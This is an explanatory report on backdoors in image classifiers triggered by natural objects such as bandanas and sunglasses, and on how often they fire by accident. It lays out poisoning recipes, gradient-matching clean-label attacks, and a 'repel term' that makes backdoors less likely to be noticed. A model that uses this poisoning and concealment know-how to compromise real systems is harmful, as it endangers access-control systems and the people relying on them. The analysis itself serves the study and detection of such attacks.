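# Accidental activation of natural-feature backdoors on benign images

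## What a natural-feature backdoor is and how it fires by accident

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that someone plants in a machine learning model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger. In an image classifier, a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, the hidden behavior is usually a particular wrong answer. When the trigger is absent, the classifier works about as well as one without a backdoor. Early research mostly used triggers that an attacker edits into the picture file, such as a small block of pixels. Later work turned to natural-feature triggers, which occur in ordinary scenes, such as sunglasses, a red balloon, or a color. These are easier to use in the real world because the attacker only has to bring the object along. But other people own sunglasses and balloons too, and their pictures can set off the backdoor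 when no attacker is present, which is called an accidental activation.

### A face recognizer with a bandana trigger

A company might control its doors with a face recognizer whose classes are the employees. Given a photo, the recognizer computes a score for every employee and returns the name with the highest score. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its scores agree as closely as possible with the labels on a set of photos, so nobody has to write rules for telling faces apart. Engineers then check the model's accuracy, the share of right answers, on test photos not used in training.

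An attacker who wants to get in as one employee, say Alice, can interfere at the training stage. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls attacks at this stage poisoning. In the simplest version the attacker photographs various people in a particular bandana, labels every photo "Alice" and slips the photos into the training data. Alice is now the target class, the wrong answer that the attacker wants. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, followed this recipe with several everyday accessories, a bandana among them. If the data hold *n* clean photos and *m* poisoned ones, training minimizes the sum

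loss on the *n* clean photos with their true names + loss on the *m* bandana photos with the name "Alice"

where the loss measures how far the model's scores are from the labels. To make both parts small, the model has to recognize faces correctly and also answer "Alice" whenever the bandana is there. The attacker never needs to touch the model itself. Subtler versions exist. Dao, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, studied attacks that leave every label correct and hide features of the trigger in faint changes to the target's own photos, so that a person who inspects the data finds no mislabeled faces.

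After training, the attacker puts on the bandana and walks up to the door. The attack success rate is the share of such photos that get the attacker's answer:

attack success rate = P(answer is "Alice" | attacker's photo, bandana in view, person is not Alice)

The last condition is needed because "Alice" is the right answer when the real Alice wears the bandana. The formal definition in *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) therefore excludes images of the target class from the count.

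Nobody defines "bandana" for the model during this procedure. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), whose poisoning method Wenger and colleagues used, defines the trigger as a function that returns 1 for every image with the chosen property and 0 for every other image. That function describes what the attacker intends, but the model learns only an approximation of it from a limited number of examples, and the approximation can be too broad. A model that links "Alice" to any patterned cloth on a face fits the poisoned photos just as well as one that links her to this particular bandana, if no other cloth appears in the training data.

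### Pixel patterns and real objects

Gu and colleagues began with a classifier for handwritten digits in grayscale images, 28 pixels on a side. One of the triggers was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner. They checked the clean images and found that this corner was always dark, so no clean digit in that dataset could contain the trigger. An attacker can't be as certain with color photographs, but can still choose a pattern so odd, and fix its position so exactly, that it will almost never appear by chance.

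The attacker cannot do a comparable check for a bandana, because shops sell bandanas, people wear them, and the attacker cannot inspect every photo the door camera will take. Wenger and colleagues call physical objects "less unique" than digital patterns and treat false positives as a weakness specific to physical backdoors.

Attackers accept this weakness because the pixel pattern is harder to use. Someone has to alter the image after the camera captures it and before the classifier receives it, which at the company's door means breaking into the company's systems. With a bandana as the trigger, an attacker only has to wear it past the camera.

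### Three kinds of accidental activation

Suppose a visitor happens to own the same bandana and wears it to a meeting. The visitor's photo is a benign trigger image: it contains the real trigger, and nobody meant anything by it. The rate at which the backdoor fires on such photos is

P(answer is "Alice" | innocent photo, the bandana in view)

A colleague in a headscarf produces a lookalike image, which contains something that resembles the trigger but is not it. Here the rate is

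P(answer is "Alice" | innocent photo, something similar in view, no bandana)

Most people who pass the camera wear nothing of the sort. Their photos are trigger-free images, and the rate is

P(answer is "Alice" | innocent photo, neither the bandana nor a deliberate lookalike in view)

All three rates exclude photos of Alice herself. Each is a false-trigger rate, the share of a stated set of benign images on which the backdoor fires, so readers need to know the set to interpret the figure. If a backdoor fired on every benign trigger image, half of the headscarf images and none of the bare-head images, three researchers could accurately report rates of 100%, 50% and 0% for the same backdoor.

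The attacker's intention determines which objects are triggers and which are only lookalikes. A blue bandana is a lookalike if the attacker chose one particular red bandana as the trigger. If the attacker wants any bandana to work, the blue one is also a trigger, and a photo of an innocent person wearing it belongs in the benign trigger set.

These are conditional probabilities, so they give the chance of an accident once a certain kind of photo has turned up. The number of accidents also depends on how often that kind of photo turns up, which can reverse the ranking. In a hypothetical example, if one visitor in 10,000 wears the bandana and the backdoor fires every time, the bandana causes one accident per 10,000 photos. If the same backdoor also fires on 1% of trigger-free photos, those photos add about 100 accidents, even though the firing rate is a hundred times lower.

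### Why better training cannot spare innocent wearers

Some backdoors are meant to work on anyone, so that the attacker or any accomplice can put on the bandana and become Alice. For these, the rate on benign trigger images is tied to the attack success rate. The classifier receives pixels, and the pixels do not record why a person put on a bandana. Two identical photos, one of a burglar and one of a visitor, must get the same answer. Over many comparable photos, then,

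P(answer is "Alice" | innocent wearer) ≈ P(answer is "Alice" | attacker wearing the bandana) = attack success rate

If the attack works 95 times out of 100, the system will also admit about 95 of every 100 innocent wearers as Alice. The rate for innocent wearers may be somewhat lower because the attacker can choose good light, face the camera and tie the cloth just as in the poisoned photos, while an innocent wearer might have it loose around the neck. But making the backdoor more robust, so that it also works in poor light and at odd angles, raises the rate for innocent wearers too. More poisoned photos or longer training can't separate the two groups, because nothing in the images distinguishes them.

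The attacker can train the model not to fire on lookalike and trigger-free images by adding contrast examples, which are correctly labeled photos of people in hats and headscarves. This may reduce robustness somewhat, but it does not conflict with the attacker's goal, because accomplices do not need a headscarf to activate the backdoor.

To keep the backdoor from firing on other people who wear the real trigger, the attacker has to change the condition that sets it off. One option is a source-specific backdoor, meant to fire only when one chosen person wears the bandana. Another is to require two objects together. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) describes how to do this with, for example, a hat and a bow tie. Each training batch of 32 images contains 12 clean images, 10 with both accessories and 10 with only one. The last group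 is included so that a hat alone does not set off the backdoor. Someone who happens to wear both can still set it off by accident, like the visitor with the bandana, but fewer people wear both.

Dao and colleagues argue that a backdoor anyone can activate has little value for an attacker, because people wearing the trigger could set it off by accident and report it.

### Why ordinary test accuracy can miss the problem

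In Gu and colleagues' scenario, a customer pays an outside party to train a model and accepts it only if its accuracy on held-out images reaches an agreed level. Those images are all clean, so the check does not measure how the model behaves when the trigger appears. In *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) make the same assumption about standard performance tests for models that give driving advice.

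One might hope that accidental activations would at least show up as unexplained errors. Whether they do is a matter of arithmetic. Each kind of image adds to the error rate at most

share of the test set that is of this kind × false-trigger rate on this kind

If a test set of 10,000 photos includes five people in the trigger bandana and the backdoor fires on all five, accuracy drops by 0.05 percentage points, perhaps from 98.00% to 97.95%. That drop is too small for an engineer to investigate, and if the test set has no bandanas, there is no drop at all. Headscarves and hats are more common than bandanas, but a company that tests on badge photos, where everyone is bareheaded, will have few of those either.

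Trigger-free images make up nearly all of an ordinary test set, so a backdoor that fired on many of them would ruin the model's accuracy, and the customer would reject it. A low rate can go unnoticed in testing, since a backdoor that fires on 0.3% of 10,000 photos causes only 30 errors among the recognizer's usual mistakes. A higher rate can also go unnoticed if the backdoor fires mostly on scenes that the test set lacks, such as photos taken at night.

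NIST also distinguishes backdoor poisoning from attacks that degrade a model on all inputs. Those attacks usually show up in standard metrics such as accuracy. Backdoor poisoning affects a small set of samples, so an average over a large test set can hide its effect.

### Subtracting the clean model's errors

A wrong "Alice" is not proof that the backdoor fired. A clean recognizer, one that went through the same training without the poisoned photos, makes mistakes too, and a scarf over the chin may make somebody look like Alice to any model. The part of a false-trigger rate that belongs to the backdoor is therefore a difference between two models on the same images:

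P(backdoored model answers "Alice" | image set) − P(clean model answers "Alice" | same image set)

If the backdoored model classifies 12% of people in headscarves as "Alice" and the clean model classifies 5% that way, the backdoor accounts for the difference of 7 percentage points.

Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, proposed this subtraction for attack success rates in text classifiers, where the correction can be very large. In one attack the trigger was a poetic writing style. On a standard set of film-review sentences rewritten in that style, the backdoored model gave the attacker's answer 93% of the time, but a clean model did so 79% of the time. They traced the clean model's high rate to two causes. Some rewritten sentences no longer resembled the training data, so any model might fail on them, and others had changed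 so much in meaning that the attacker's answer was now correct. Their formula takes the absolute value of the difference. For accidental activations it is better to keep the sign, because a negative result means that the backdoored model gives the attacker's answer less often than the clean one.

Natural triggers in images can also cause errors in a model that has no backdoor. Dao and colleagues chose a target person who wore black eyeglasses in most training photos and another who wore nothing on the face. They added no sunglasses photos to the training data. The resulting model still misidentified the second person as the target in about 26% of photos with sunglasses. They suggest that the sunglasses resembled the target's eyeglasses and covered the parts of the face on which the model relied. Without a clean model for comparison, an evaluator would have attributed all of those errors to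 a backdoor.

*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) uses another correction, counting an attack as successful only on images that the backdoored model classified correctly before the trigger was added. This suits triggers that a researcher pastes into existing pictures, but a photo of a visitor who arrives wearing a headscarf has no earlier version without the trigger. The method also still counts any errors caused by the object covering the face, which a clean model would make too. Comparison with a clean model works better for accidental activations, although few studies of natural triggers report it for their benign images.

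### What the papers call these rates

Researchers have no common vocabulary for natural-feature backdoors. Besides the work on faces and driving, the table includes *BEAT* and *CIS-BA*. *BEAT* (Zhan, Ha and colleagues, 2025) plants backdoors in models that steer simulated household robots. *CIS-BA* (2025) attacks software that locates objects in video, using a spatial relation between two objects as the trigger.

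| Name in the paper | Source | Images or scenes counted | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Wenger and colleagues | People in accessories other than the trigger, many of them similar to it | Lookalike |
| False positive rate | Dao and colleagues | The one person meant to use the backdoor, wearing similar objects | Lookalike |
| Suspicion rate | Dao and colleagues | Other people wearing the real trigger | Benign trigger |
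| False attack rate | Ni and colleagues | Unedited street photos | Trigger-free, at least nominally |
| False triggering rate | Zhan and colleagues | Household tasks in which the robot never sees the trigger | Trigger-free |
| False trigger rate | *CIS-BA* | Video frames that do not meet the spatial condition | Closest to lookalike |

The street photos are labeled trigger-free, but some may contain a trigger. Ni and colleagues used them without screening, and one of their triggers was a traffic cone, which may well appear on a street. The term "false positive rate" is ambiguous because both face-recognition papers also use it for the share of clean images that a defense wrongly flags as suspicious.

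Studies also measure false triggering over different units. Zhan and colleagues measure it per task. The robot takes in many images during a task, and the whole task counts as a false trigger if the backdoor fires by accident even once. If a backdoor fired on 0.5% of individual images, independently each time, a task with 20 images would have a false triggering rate of 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%. The same backdoor can therefore have a per-task rate nearly 20 times its per-image rate.

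## Controlled tests with lookalike accessories

Researchers can measure how often lookalikes activate a backdoor by planting one in a model, showing the model people wearing objects similar to the trigger, and counting the wrong answers. Three groups did this with face recognizers between 2017 and 2021 and found activation rates from 0% to 100%. Much of that variation probably comes from which accessories people happened to wear in the clean training photos, a factor none of the groups set out to study.

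### Wrong keys

In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), Chen, Liu and colleagues called the trigger a key and tested whether a wrong key would also work. They excluded photos of the target and measured the share of the remaining wrong-key photos that the model identified as the target. They said an effective attack should score 0%.

The researchers used a public collection of about 600,000 frames from YouTube videos, showing 1,283 people. To poison the training data, they pasted a picture of purple sunglasses or black-framed reading glasses onto faces and labeled the results with the target's name. With medium-sized glasses, 57 such images were enough for an attack success rate of about 90%. When they tested other glasses, the model never produced the target's name. Other glasses also had a 0% success rate in a further experiment in which five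 friends of the researchers posed in real glasses.

Chen and colleagues scored the attack strictly, counting it as successful only if the model gave its answer a probability above 0.85, but counting activation by a wrong key at any probability. However, they used a narrow range of wrong keys, described as different sunglasses and reading glasses. They show one pair of each and don't give a total. They report no test with hats, scarves or masks.

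### Twenty-six everyday accessories

Wenger and colleagues tried a much wider range of objects and got very different results, published in the supplement to the 2021 conference version of their study. They photographed ten volunteers with a phone, indoors and outdoors, taking 535 photos without a trigger and 2,670 with one of seven objects. They then used fine-tuning, a shortcut that suits small datasets. They took three networks already trained on large datasets to recognize faces, replaced the final layer with one for the ten volunteers, and retrained only the last two layers.

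Each backdoored model had one trigger and one target, and each of the ten volunteers served as the target in turn. Wenger and colleagues found that when poisoned photos made up a quarter of the training data, the bandana and the sunglasses worked on 94% to 100% of the attacker's photos, depending on the network.

They chose these two triggers for the lookalike test and took new photos of the volunteers wearing one of 26 everyday accessories. Most were headbands, hats, eyeglasses, masks and scarves in various colors. A few, such as a necklace, don't look much like either trigger.

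More than half of the 26 accessories activated the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time, and headbands and hats had especially high rates. The sunglasses backdoor activated less often, averaging 20% across the same accessories. In a follow-up test of 15 other pairs of sunglasses, only one pair activated it at all.

Wenger and colleagues do not report how often a clean model would have made the same mistakes. Arithmetic limits how much this omission matters, because each wrong answer names only one person. Suppose that a clean model misidentifies a share *e* of the people in some hat. If all ten volunteers contribute equally many photos and each takes a turn as the target, the rate at which the model names the target by mistake averages

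*e* / (10 − 1)

Even if the hat fooled the clean model every time, the average would be 1/9, or about 11%, so a rate above 50% must come mostly from the backdoor. The 20% average for sunglasses is closer to 11%, so the backdoor might account for as little as 9 percentage points of it.

Although other sunglasses most closely resemble the trigger pair, 14 of the 15 pairs never activated the backdoor. A mix of hats, masks and scarves activated it more often than the other sunglasses did.

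### Removing the eyeglass wearers

Wenger and colleagues traced this to the clean training photos, where three of the ten volunteers wore eyeglasses. They removed those three people and trained new sunglasses backdoors on the remaining seven. All 15 pairs of sunglasses activated the new backdoors every time, and the average activation rate for the other 26 accessories rose above 50%.

Training explains why a few pairs of ordinary eyeglasses could matter so much. A network doesn't store its behavior as written rules, but it helps to imagine that training could choose among these conditions for answering with the target's name:

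- the attacker's sunglasses are on the face
- any glasses are on the face
- anything at all is on the face

All of these conditions fit the poisoned photos equally well, so only the clean photos can determine which one the model learns. If the three eyeglass wearers kept their glasses on for every picture, a model that treated any glasses as the trigger would misidentify all three, or two if the third was the target. Errors on 20% to 30% of the clean photos would produce a high loss, and training would push the model toward a narrower condition. Wenger and colleagues reported that the sunglasses models scored 99% to 100% on clean test photos, so these models could hardly have been treating glasses in general as the trigger.

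The eyeglass photos served as contrast examples, although nobody had taken them for that purpose. They trained the model not to predict the target from eyewear alone. Once the three people were removed, training no longer penalized the backdoor for firing on any glasses. If the other seven wore nothing on their faces, training didn't penalize it for firing on any accessory either, which would explain why hats and scarves became more effective along with the sunglasses.

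The same account explains why training images of eyeglass wearers did so little to narrow the bandana backdoor. A model that predicts the target label whenever it detects cloth around a head makes no mistakes on people in eyeglasses. Contrast examples narrow a backdoor only if they contradict the overgeneralization that the model would otherwise learn.

Removing three people introduced a confound, because it also cut the number of classes from ten to seven and the number of clean photos by roughly 30%. Lucky guesses cannot explain the jump, since having fewer classes raises the ceiling for a clean model only from 1/9 to 1/6, or about 17%. But a model with fewer faces to tell apart may need less facial detail, which might make a crude trigger easier to learn. A better comparison would remove three people who do not wear glasses, or keep all ten and photograph the three with their glasses off.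 Wenger and colleagues report neither. The eyewear explanation is still more convincing, because it accounts for why the 15 pairs almost never activated the backdoor before the removal and did so 100% of the time afterward.

Who wears the glasses also matters. In the clean-model test by Dao and colleagues, where the target wore black eyeglasses, two networks mistook another person in sunglasses for the target in about 26% and 16% of photos. After the researchers added 12 correctly labeled photos of the target in sunglasses, the rates rose to 75% and 55%.

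To test the cause, the researchers started with a training set that included 23 photos of the target in sunglasses and deleted the 34 target photos whose internal features most resembled those of the other person in sunglasses. The accidental activation rate fell from 62% to 6%, well below the 26% they had measured with no sunglasses in the training data. When they instead deleted 34 of the target's photos at random, the rate was 70%. So the target's ordinary eyeglasses had contributed to the activations. A model learns to use eyewear as a cue for the target when the target wears it in training photos, and learns to ignore it when other people do. However, this experiment covered only one pair of people and 121 test photos.

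### Adding photos of other bandanas

An attacker can also add contrast examples deliberately. Wenger and colleagues tested this method, which they call "false positive training", on the bandana backdoor. They photographed their volunteers in five other bandanas in random styles and colors, labeled each photo with the wearer's real name and added the photos to the training data. They then retrained the bandana models for every target and repeated the test with the same 26 accessories. False-trigger rates fell substantially, but some accidental activations remained.

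This supports the explanation for the eyeglasses, since here the number of people stayed the same. It also shows that contrast examples can work on objects they do not contain. The test accessories included headbands, hats and scarves but no other bandanas, so the model must have learned something from the five bandanas that carried over to other headwear. It is unknown whether a sixth bandana would have activated the backdoor. Wenger and colleagues also do not report the attack success rate after retraining, so it is unclear how much, if at all, retraining weakens the attack.

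*Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* provides some evidence on whether contrast examples weaken the attack. It describes ten models with backdoors triggered by two accessories worn together, and the training images with only one accessory served as contrast examples. The models gave the attacker's answer on 99.95% of images with both accessories and on 1.2% of images with just one, so contrast examples need not weaken the attack. But the researchers tested with the same accessories they had used in training, which is an easier task than using photos of bandanas to stop a hat from activating the backdoor.

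### Choosing a trigger

Wenger and colleagues concluded that an attacker must choose an object unusual enough that similar objects do not activate the backdoor, but common enough that wearing it draws no attention. They add that accidental activations could make the model's owner suspicious. The two requirements conflict because inconspicuous objects tend to have many lookalikes.

The eyeglass experiment complicates this advice, because the same sunglasses made a specific trigger with one training set and a far too broad one with another. An attacker who can add poisoned photos may not know what the rest of the data contains, and so may not know how specific the trigger will be. Contrast examples reduce this uncertainty, but the attacker has to guess which lookalikes will turn up. Dao and colleagues consider it impossible to anticipate them all. In their tests, a fake-beard backdoor fired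 on about half of the lookalike photos, while a sunglasses backdoor fired on fewer than 1%.

Wenger and colleagues found that clip-on earrings, a small object at the edge of the face, were a weak trigger, with attack success rates of 58% to 85%. They also damaged the model's performance on people who wore no accessory. Clean models scored 99% to 100% on ordinary photos, while the three networks with the earring backdoor scored 92%, 89% and 63%. Many of the misidentified people were identified as the target.

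The researchers attribute this to face recognizers relying on the middle of the face and making little use of the ears. Because the network could not make much use of the earrings, it tied the target's name to facial features in the poisoned photos that innocent people also have. Two checks support this explanation. When the researchers digitally moved the earrings to the center of the face, attack success on one network rose from 69% to 99% and accuracy returned to 100%. When they moved the bandana down to the neck, accuracy on another network dropped from 100% to 66%. An off-face trigger can therefore cause accidental activations on images without a trigger, which are far more common at most entrances than images with lookalike accessories.

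### Searching for the worst lookalike

The researchers picked the objects in all of these tests by hand, but a search can find much more effective ones. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* used the same image collection and type of network as Chen and colleagues. It tested 50 backdoored models, each triggered by a different accessory, such as a hat, a fake mustache or a pair of sunglasses. A second set of 50 accessories was similar but not identical, with a different style of red sunglasses, for example. For each backdoored model, a program searched the second set for the accessory, position and size that activated the backdoor most often.

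The accessories the search found activated the backdoors on 94% of images on average, close to the 99% for the real triggers. In 13 of the 50 models, none of the five highest-ranked accessories matched the trigger in both type and color. The search found an accessory that worked on more than 80% of images in all but four of the 50 models, so an accessory of a different type or color was enough in at least nine of those 13.

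This seems to contradict the 0% from Chen and colleagues, but a search reports the best result out of many attempts. Suppose that each lookalike has a 1 in 15 chance of firing a backdoor, which was the share of sunglasses that did so in the ten-person test by Wenger and colleagues. If 50 lookalikes were independent of one another, the chance that at least one of them worked would be

1 − (14/15)⁵⁰ ≈ 97%

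A researcher who tries a handful of glasses could easily get 0%, while a program that tries 50 accessories nearly always succeeds. The programs also controlled where each accessory sat on the face, and the attackers used 500 poisoned images per model, many more than the 57 Chen and colleagues needed. The 94% is much too high as an estimate of how often an ordinary visitor will fire the backdoor. It is more useful as evidence that effective lookalikes exist even when the clean data covers more than a thousand people, some of whom almost certainly wear glasses.

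The figure also lacks a clean-model comparison. A separate test used the same method to search for an accessory that would make a network give any single name on more than 80% of images. The search succeeded for 94% of backdoored networks and half of the clean ones, so some accessories can push a clean face recognizer toward one person's name with no attacker involved. This does not mean that half of the 94% is spurious, because an accessory that produces any one of 1,283 names is far easier to find than one that produces a particular target's name.

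### Small samples and older networks

These experiments are several years old. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, which reports the search experiment, went online in June 2025 but had been accepted for a 2021 conference. The three networks that Wenger and colleagues used have designs from 2014 to 2016.

Fine-tuning could in principle have made their backdoors broader, because the fixed layers had been trained to tell faces apart, which did not require telling one bandana from another. But Chen and colleagues also tested their attack while retraining only a network's last layer, and wrong keys still scored 0%, so fixed layers alone do not make a trigger broad.

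The small number of people is a more serious limit. With ten volunteers, three pairs of eyeglasses were enough to change the activation rate from almost zero to 100%. Wenger and colleagues also planted backdoors in recognizers with up to 500 people, and both triggers still worked more than 95% of the time, but they did not repeat the lookalike test on those recognizers. A staff of 500 would include many eyeglass wearers, so a sunglasses backdoor in a real company would probably behave more like the ten-person version than the seven-person one. The bandana result may carry over better, because few people wear headbands or hats in a badge photo, but neither prediction has been tested.

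Dao and colleagues (2024) came closest to repeating the earlier study. They also used ten volunteers and fine-tuned networks, including two of the earlier study's three designs. They picked three lookalikes for each trigger by changing its size, color or shape, or by choosing something worn in a similar place. They call this selection "entirely subjective" and warn against using the rates to rank triggers, since different lookalikes could reverse the order. Nobody appears to have repeated the eyeglass experiment on a newer type of vision model, or with the number of people held constant.

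## Tests with innocent people who wear the trigger

Contrast examples can teach a model to ignore headscarves, but they don't stop the backdoor from firing when an innocent visitor wears the same kind of bandana as the attacker. A backdoor that works for anyone who wears the bandana fires about as often for that visitor as for the attacker. To prevent this, the attacker has to make the backdoor depend on the face as well as the accessory. Dao and colleagues built such backdoors and measured how often they still fired for the wrong person.

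### Tying the trigger to one person

Suppose that Bob, an employee, wants the door to open for him as Alice. A source-specific backdoor should answer "Alice" when Bob wears the bandana and give everyone else's real name whether they wear one or not. In symbols, the attacker wants

P(answer is "Alice" | Bob, bandana in view) ≈ 1

P(answer is "Alice" | anyone except Bob and Alice, bandana in view) ≈ 0

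A model can satisfy both conditions because Bob's face is visible in the photo.

If the attacker adds only photos of Bob in the bandana, labeled "Alice", a model that labels everyone in a bandana "Alice" would also fit the data. The attacker can rule out this broader rule by also adding photos of other people in the bandana, labeled with their real names.

Tang, Wang and colleagues used this method in *Demon in the Variant* (2019) and called the correctly labeled photos cover images. In this report's terms, these are contrast examples that contain the real trigger. The triggers were digital patterns, and the researchers mainly wanted to get past backdoor detectors, not to spare innocent people. Several detectors of the time assumed that a trigger would push an image of any class into the target class, which a source-specific trigger does not do. Tang and colleagues also proposed a detector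 for such backdoors, which looks for a class whose images form two distinct groups inside the network.

The attacker has to balance the number of cover images against the number of poisoned photos. If there are too few cover images, other people wearing the trigger can also activate the backdoor, but adding too many can weaken it for Bob. Researchers who build these attacks have found it hard to get a high attack success rate while keeping the activation rate for other wearers low.

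### Hiding Bob in Alice's photos

Dao and colleagues could not use cover images because they wanted a training set in which no photo shows the trigger. Their attacker only makes faint changes to some of Alice's photos. Gradient matching was the most effective of the three methods they compared. In this method, a program adjusts the pixels until a training step on Alice's altered photos would move the model's weights in nearly the same direction as a step on photos of Bob in the trigger, labeled "Alice". At the stronger of the two settings they tried, each color value could change by about 16 on a scale from 0 to 255.

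They argue that this makes the backdoor source-specific without any cover images. The altered photos contain traces of both Bob's face and the accessory, so the model should connect "Alice" with the combination. However, the program's basic goal is only that Bob wearing the trigger should be classified as Alice. It includes no penalty if Carol is also classified as Alice when she wears the same sunglasses.

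To find out how often accidental activation happens, the researchers collected 8,104 photos in addition to the 3,344 clean photos and 9,790 trigger photos they already had. The volunteers were nine men and one woman, all Asian, and the photos covered indoor and outdoor settings in different weather and from different camera angles. The researchers reported a false positive rate for Bob wearing accessories that resembled the trigger, and a suspicion rate for other people wearing the real trigger.

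With a fake beard as the trigger, the backdoor fired on 50.8% of the lookalike photos and 12.5% of the photos of other wearers. With sunglasses, it fired on 0.7% and 13.9%, respectively. The fake-beard backdoor was therefore fairly specific to Bob, but it often fired on lookalike beards. The sunglasses backdoor almost never fired on lookalike glasses, but it still fired for other people about one time in seven.

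Both suspicion rates are far below the near-100% attack success rates that gradient matching can reach, so the backdoor depends largely on Bob's face.

An average over several people can hide large differences between them. Of ten volunteers, eight are neither Bob nor Alice. If each of the eight contributed the same number of photos, the suspicion rate would be 12.5% whether the backdoor always fired for one of them and never for the other seven, or fired on one photo in eight for everybody. The first backdoor would misidentify one person as Alice every time they wore the accessory, while the second would occasionally misidentify each of the eight, who might blame the errors on poor light.

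### A penalty for firing on other people

To lower the suspicion rate, Dao and colleagues changed the goal of the program that alters Alice's photos. The attacker first collects photos of the other people wearing the trigger. The program then minimizes a sum of two parts:

loss on photos of Bob in the trigger, with the name "Alice" + penalty for answering "Alice" on photos of other people in the trigger

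They call the second part a repel term. It serves the same purpose as cover images, but the photos of the other people never enter the victim's training data. The program uses them only to calculate how to alter the photos of Alice.

| Photos tested | Fake beard | Fake beard, with penalty | Sunglasses | Sunglasses, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob in lookalikes | 50.8% | 49.7% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
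| Other people in the real trigger | 12.5% | 3.9% | 13.9% | 2.5% |

The penalty reduced the suspicion rate by about two thirds for the fake beard and about four fifths for the sunglasses, and the attack still worked about as well for Bob. The lookalike rates barely changed, which makes sense because the penalty applies only to photos of the real trigger. A model can learn to recognize Carol in a fake beard without learning how Bob looks in something similar.

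Dao and colleagues addressed only one of the two errors. They explain that a face recognizer has a fixed list of names, so the attacker can include every other person on it in the penalty, but no such list exists for lookalikes.

This argument is weaker at a real door than in a test with ten volunteers, because couriers, visitors and new employees who are not on the recognizer's list also pass the camera. A recognizer that must choose a name from its list will misidentify each of them, and the penalty does not prevent it from choosing Alice's name for a courier who wears the sunglasses. The suspicion rates of 3.9% and 2.5% apply only to people who were already on the list.

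The penalty also makes the attack somewhat harder to carry out and hide. Bob would need photos of his colleagues wearing the trigger, and asking several hundred people to pose in a fake beard would attract attention. He could instead paste the accessory onto ordinary staff photos, but pasted triggers were often a poor substitute for photographed ones in the same group's later poisoning experiments.

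Those experiments appear in the version presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* by Dao, Doan and Wong. That version leaves out the analysis of accidental activations, and the figures above come from the November 2024 version. The conference paper adds 90 public figures to the ten volunteers, which makes the recognizer more like one that a company would use, but only the volunteers have trigger photos. For a given Bob and Alice, the researchers could therefore apply the penalty or measure the suspicion rate on only eight of the other 98 people.

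### Which error matters more to the attacker

Dao and colleagues consider the suspicion rate more important than the false positive rate, because innocent wearers may report the error. One way to test this view is to count how many accidents of each kind a company would have. Suppose it employs 500 people who all pass the camera equally often and have the same habits of dress. For every photo of Bob there are then 498 photos of people who are neither Bob nor Alice. Bob's lookalikes cause as many accidents as other people's real triggers when

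(how common lookalikes are) / (how common the trigger is) = 498 × suspicion rate / false positive rate

For the sunglasses without the penalty, the right side is 498 × 13.9 / 0.7, or nearly 10,000. Lookalikes would have to be that many times as common as the real glasses for Bob to cause more accidents than other wearers, so the other wearers would almost certainly cause more. For the fake beard, the same calculation gives about 120, or about 40 with the penalty. Hardly anyone wears a fake beard to work, so if the backdoor also reacted to scarves or face masks, these could easily be 40 times as common, and Bob would then cause most of the accidents.

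The two kinds of accident have different consequences, so the count alone does not refute the researchers' view. If Bob is the attacker or an accomplice, he knows why the model identifies him as Alice when he wears a scarf. He has good reason to keep quiet about it, and he can stop wearing scarves to work. Carol doesn't know that the backdoor exists, so she has no reason to avoid the trigger or hide the mistake. As long as Bob is involved in the attack, the suspicion rate is the better guide to his risk of exposure.

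The two measures leave out other people who wear lookalikes. In a company, this group would be much larger than either group the researchers tested, since it combines 498 people with all the objects that resemble the trigger. Wenger and colleagues tested lookalikes on many wearers, but their backdoors were meant to work for anyone. A source-specific backdoor should fire less often on this group, because both the face and the object are wrong. But even a low rate could cause many accidents. If lookalikes were 40 times as common as the fake beard and the backdoor fired on only 1% of the people wearing them, they would cause about ten times as many accidents as the fake beard itself, which sets off the backdoor on 3.9% of people. An attacker who looked only at the suspicion rate would miss most of the accidents caused by lookalikes.

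### When the source is a whole category

A source-specific backdoor does not activate for innocent people who wear the trigger, because its source class is one person who knowingly takes part in the attack. If the source class is a category, such as cats, this protection largely disappears.

In the 2026 paper, Dao and colleagues trained a classifier on photos of 46 animal species. One of their backdoors was meant to make it classify a cat as a koala when a tennis ball was in the picture. The backdoor is technically source-specific, since a dog with a tennis ball should still be classified as a dog. But cats often play with balls, and their owners photograph them, so an owner's ordinary, benign photo of a cat, the source class, can activate the backdoor.

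The attack success rate is therefore also an estimate of the accidental activation rate on such photos. With gradient matching, the rate was 95% when the researchers retrained only the network's last layer and 75% when they retrained the whole network. Their test photos show real cats with balls, much like an owner's pictures. The estimate may be somewhat high because the researchers had also used half of the trigger photos in the test to design the poison.

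Penalizing the backdoor for firing on other classes would not prevent these accidental activations, because the innocent photos belong to the class that the attacker chose. The attacker would have to narrow the source to one particular cat or require a second object in the picture.

The lookalike rate also becomes more important, because Bob can avoid wearing things that resemble his trigger, but an attacker can't control the toys in other people's cat photos. An orange or a yellow rubber ball could set off the backdoor in any of those photos. The researchers' preference for the suspicion rate therefore depends on the source being a single, cooperative person.

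### Targets who already wear something similar

The target's ordinary photos can also make a source-specific backdoor less specific. When Dao and colleagues tested a clean model, a target's everyday black eyeglasses led it to mistake another person in sunglasses for that target about 26% of the time. They call this effect dataset bias.

The researchers randomly chose five pairs of a source person and a target. They attacked each pair by adding unaltered, correctly labeled photos of the target in the sunglasses to the training data. For the pair whose target wore eyeglasses, the model misidentified the source person in sunglasses 35% of the time when such photos made up 5% of the target's training data, though the rate varied widely between runs. When they made up 10%, the rate was about 82%. For the other four pairs, it was 0% at both levels.

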